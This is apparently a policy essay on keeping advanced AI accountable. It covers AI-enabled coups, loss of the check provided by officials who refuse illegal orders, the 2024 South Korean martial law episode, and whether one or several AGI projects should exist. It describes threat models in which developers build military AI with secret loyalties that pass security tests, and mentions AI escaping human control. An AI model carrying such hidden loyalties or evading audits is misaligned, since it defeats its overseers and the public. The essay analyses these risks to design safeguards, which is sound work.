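*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that rulers, even dictators, have always needed people such as soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and that advanced AI could end this dependence. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass security tests but obey someone else. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

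This reverses the earlier worry about the chain of delegation. With five links that each kept 90% of control, voters got what they wanted from the programme's manager 59% of the time, and the president got what he wanted 66% of the time. If AI takes over the work below the president and raises each of his four links to 99%, he gets his way 96% of the time, while the link between him and the voters stays at 90%. The figure for voters also rises, to 86%, which makes the chain look much more democratic, but some of the failures that disappeared were officials refusing to do something illegal.

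Such refusals mattered in South Korea on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Yoon's authority over the troops came from the voters who elected him, and the legislature survived partly because people under his command did not fully carry out their orders.

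O'Keefe explains that soldiers and civil servants behave like this because they have their own values, a duty to obey the law, and good reason to fear prosecution or disgrace. An AI system may have none of these unless its designers put something similar in place.

Officials also refuse orders for bad reasons. The CIA resisted the Senate for years, and some of its interrogators used techniques that headquarters had not authorised. Glennon would say that more obedient staff would finally put the president in charge. But if the president alone controlled the system, the power that officials lost would go to him and not to Congress or the courts.

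O'Keefe has argued elsewhere that government AI should refuse illegal instructions. This would restore part of the check, but someone has to tell the system what the law is. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers said that waterboarding was legal, and a system trained to follow their opinions would have complied with an order to use it. O'Keefe also warns that clever systems would find gaps in the law.

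*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes how an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances gradually, without a sudden coup. It also describes how a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, so a lab executive could pose the same danger without holding public office.

Davidson and colleagues recommended rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and more oversight of AI projects. They also recommended that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, as the Department of Defense began to do in 2026. Having several suppliers makes it harder for one developer's hidden loyalties to compromise the whole government, but it does not check the president's power if every contract allows "any lawful use" and every model follows his officials' instructions.

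### One accountable holder or several rivals

Whether one body or several should hold AGI affects all these proposals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out arguments on both sides.

A single project would not be racing other Western projects, so it could pause for safety without losing to a competitor at home. The government could protect one project more easily, although that project would also be a more tempting target. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that one project could apply a single set of danger thresholds, whereas a company may lower its own because a rival has. Hamilton's point about knowing whom to blame also favours a single project, and a committee with a small staff can watch one project more closely than five.

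Several projects would contain more people with the expertise and motive to expose a rival's misconduct. They would compete to sell their systems, so the rest of society would have access to better AI and depend less on whoever was in charge. They would also have weaker ties to the government, partly because a president has limited attention. A single project could promise to share its models and accept outside checks, but Forethought argues that such promises are easier to abandon than competition is to escape. It asks what would stop the project from ignoring the checks once it had enormous power.

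Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It is very uncertain about this, and warns against being confident that centralising would be good. The conclusion depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. The researchers put the risk of catastrophe from this below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thought the risk much higher might reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for the ability to stop AI development.

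On the four tests, competition between companies can partly substitute for public information and control, because rivals can reveal each other's faults and give customers an alternative. It does nothing for authorisation or removal, because the public still has no vote. The companies may also share interests, as Google and Microsoft do through their Anthropic shares. A single government project does better on authorisation and removal on paper, but if its overseers fail, no other body has comparable power to resist it.

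Forethought suggests two compromises. In the first, a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. In the second, several companies could continue to build AI but would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. The second seems better for legitimacy because Congress could design the approving body openly and give it the power to refuse, and no one would control every advanced system. It would also be easier to merge several projects later than to break up one that had become more powerful than the government supervising it. But this argument assumes that the approving body could keep companies from competing recklessly, and a mistake about that could also be permanent.

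### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Tests it would improve | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's approval votes | Control strongly, and information | Congress may block useful systems, and development needs no vote |
| Harris and Harris's chain of command | Control over the project's staff, and some information | Little check on the president, and less budget power for Congress |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Control over safety decisions, and information for auditors | Long pauses, and members whom the president could probably dismiss |
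| Bostrom's global shares | Information through investor filings, and some foreign control | Votes follow money, and the state gives up the power to nationalise |
| Forethought's licensed rivals | Information and control | Racing, and no public power to remove executives |

Hardly any of the proposals would make it easier to remove the people in control. The shareholders in Bostrom's proposal could replace a board unless the founders held most of the votes. O'Keefe could fairly claim that the congressional votes he proposes would help indirectly, because members who approved a dangerous system would have to defend their recorded votes at the next election.

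Congress could build one part of these designs without a new AI law. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science. It stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the statute that established it, so restoring it would only require money in the annual bill that pays for Congress's own operations. Each chamber can also hire specialists for its committees within its existing budget, and the president has no say in whom it chooses.
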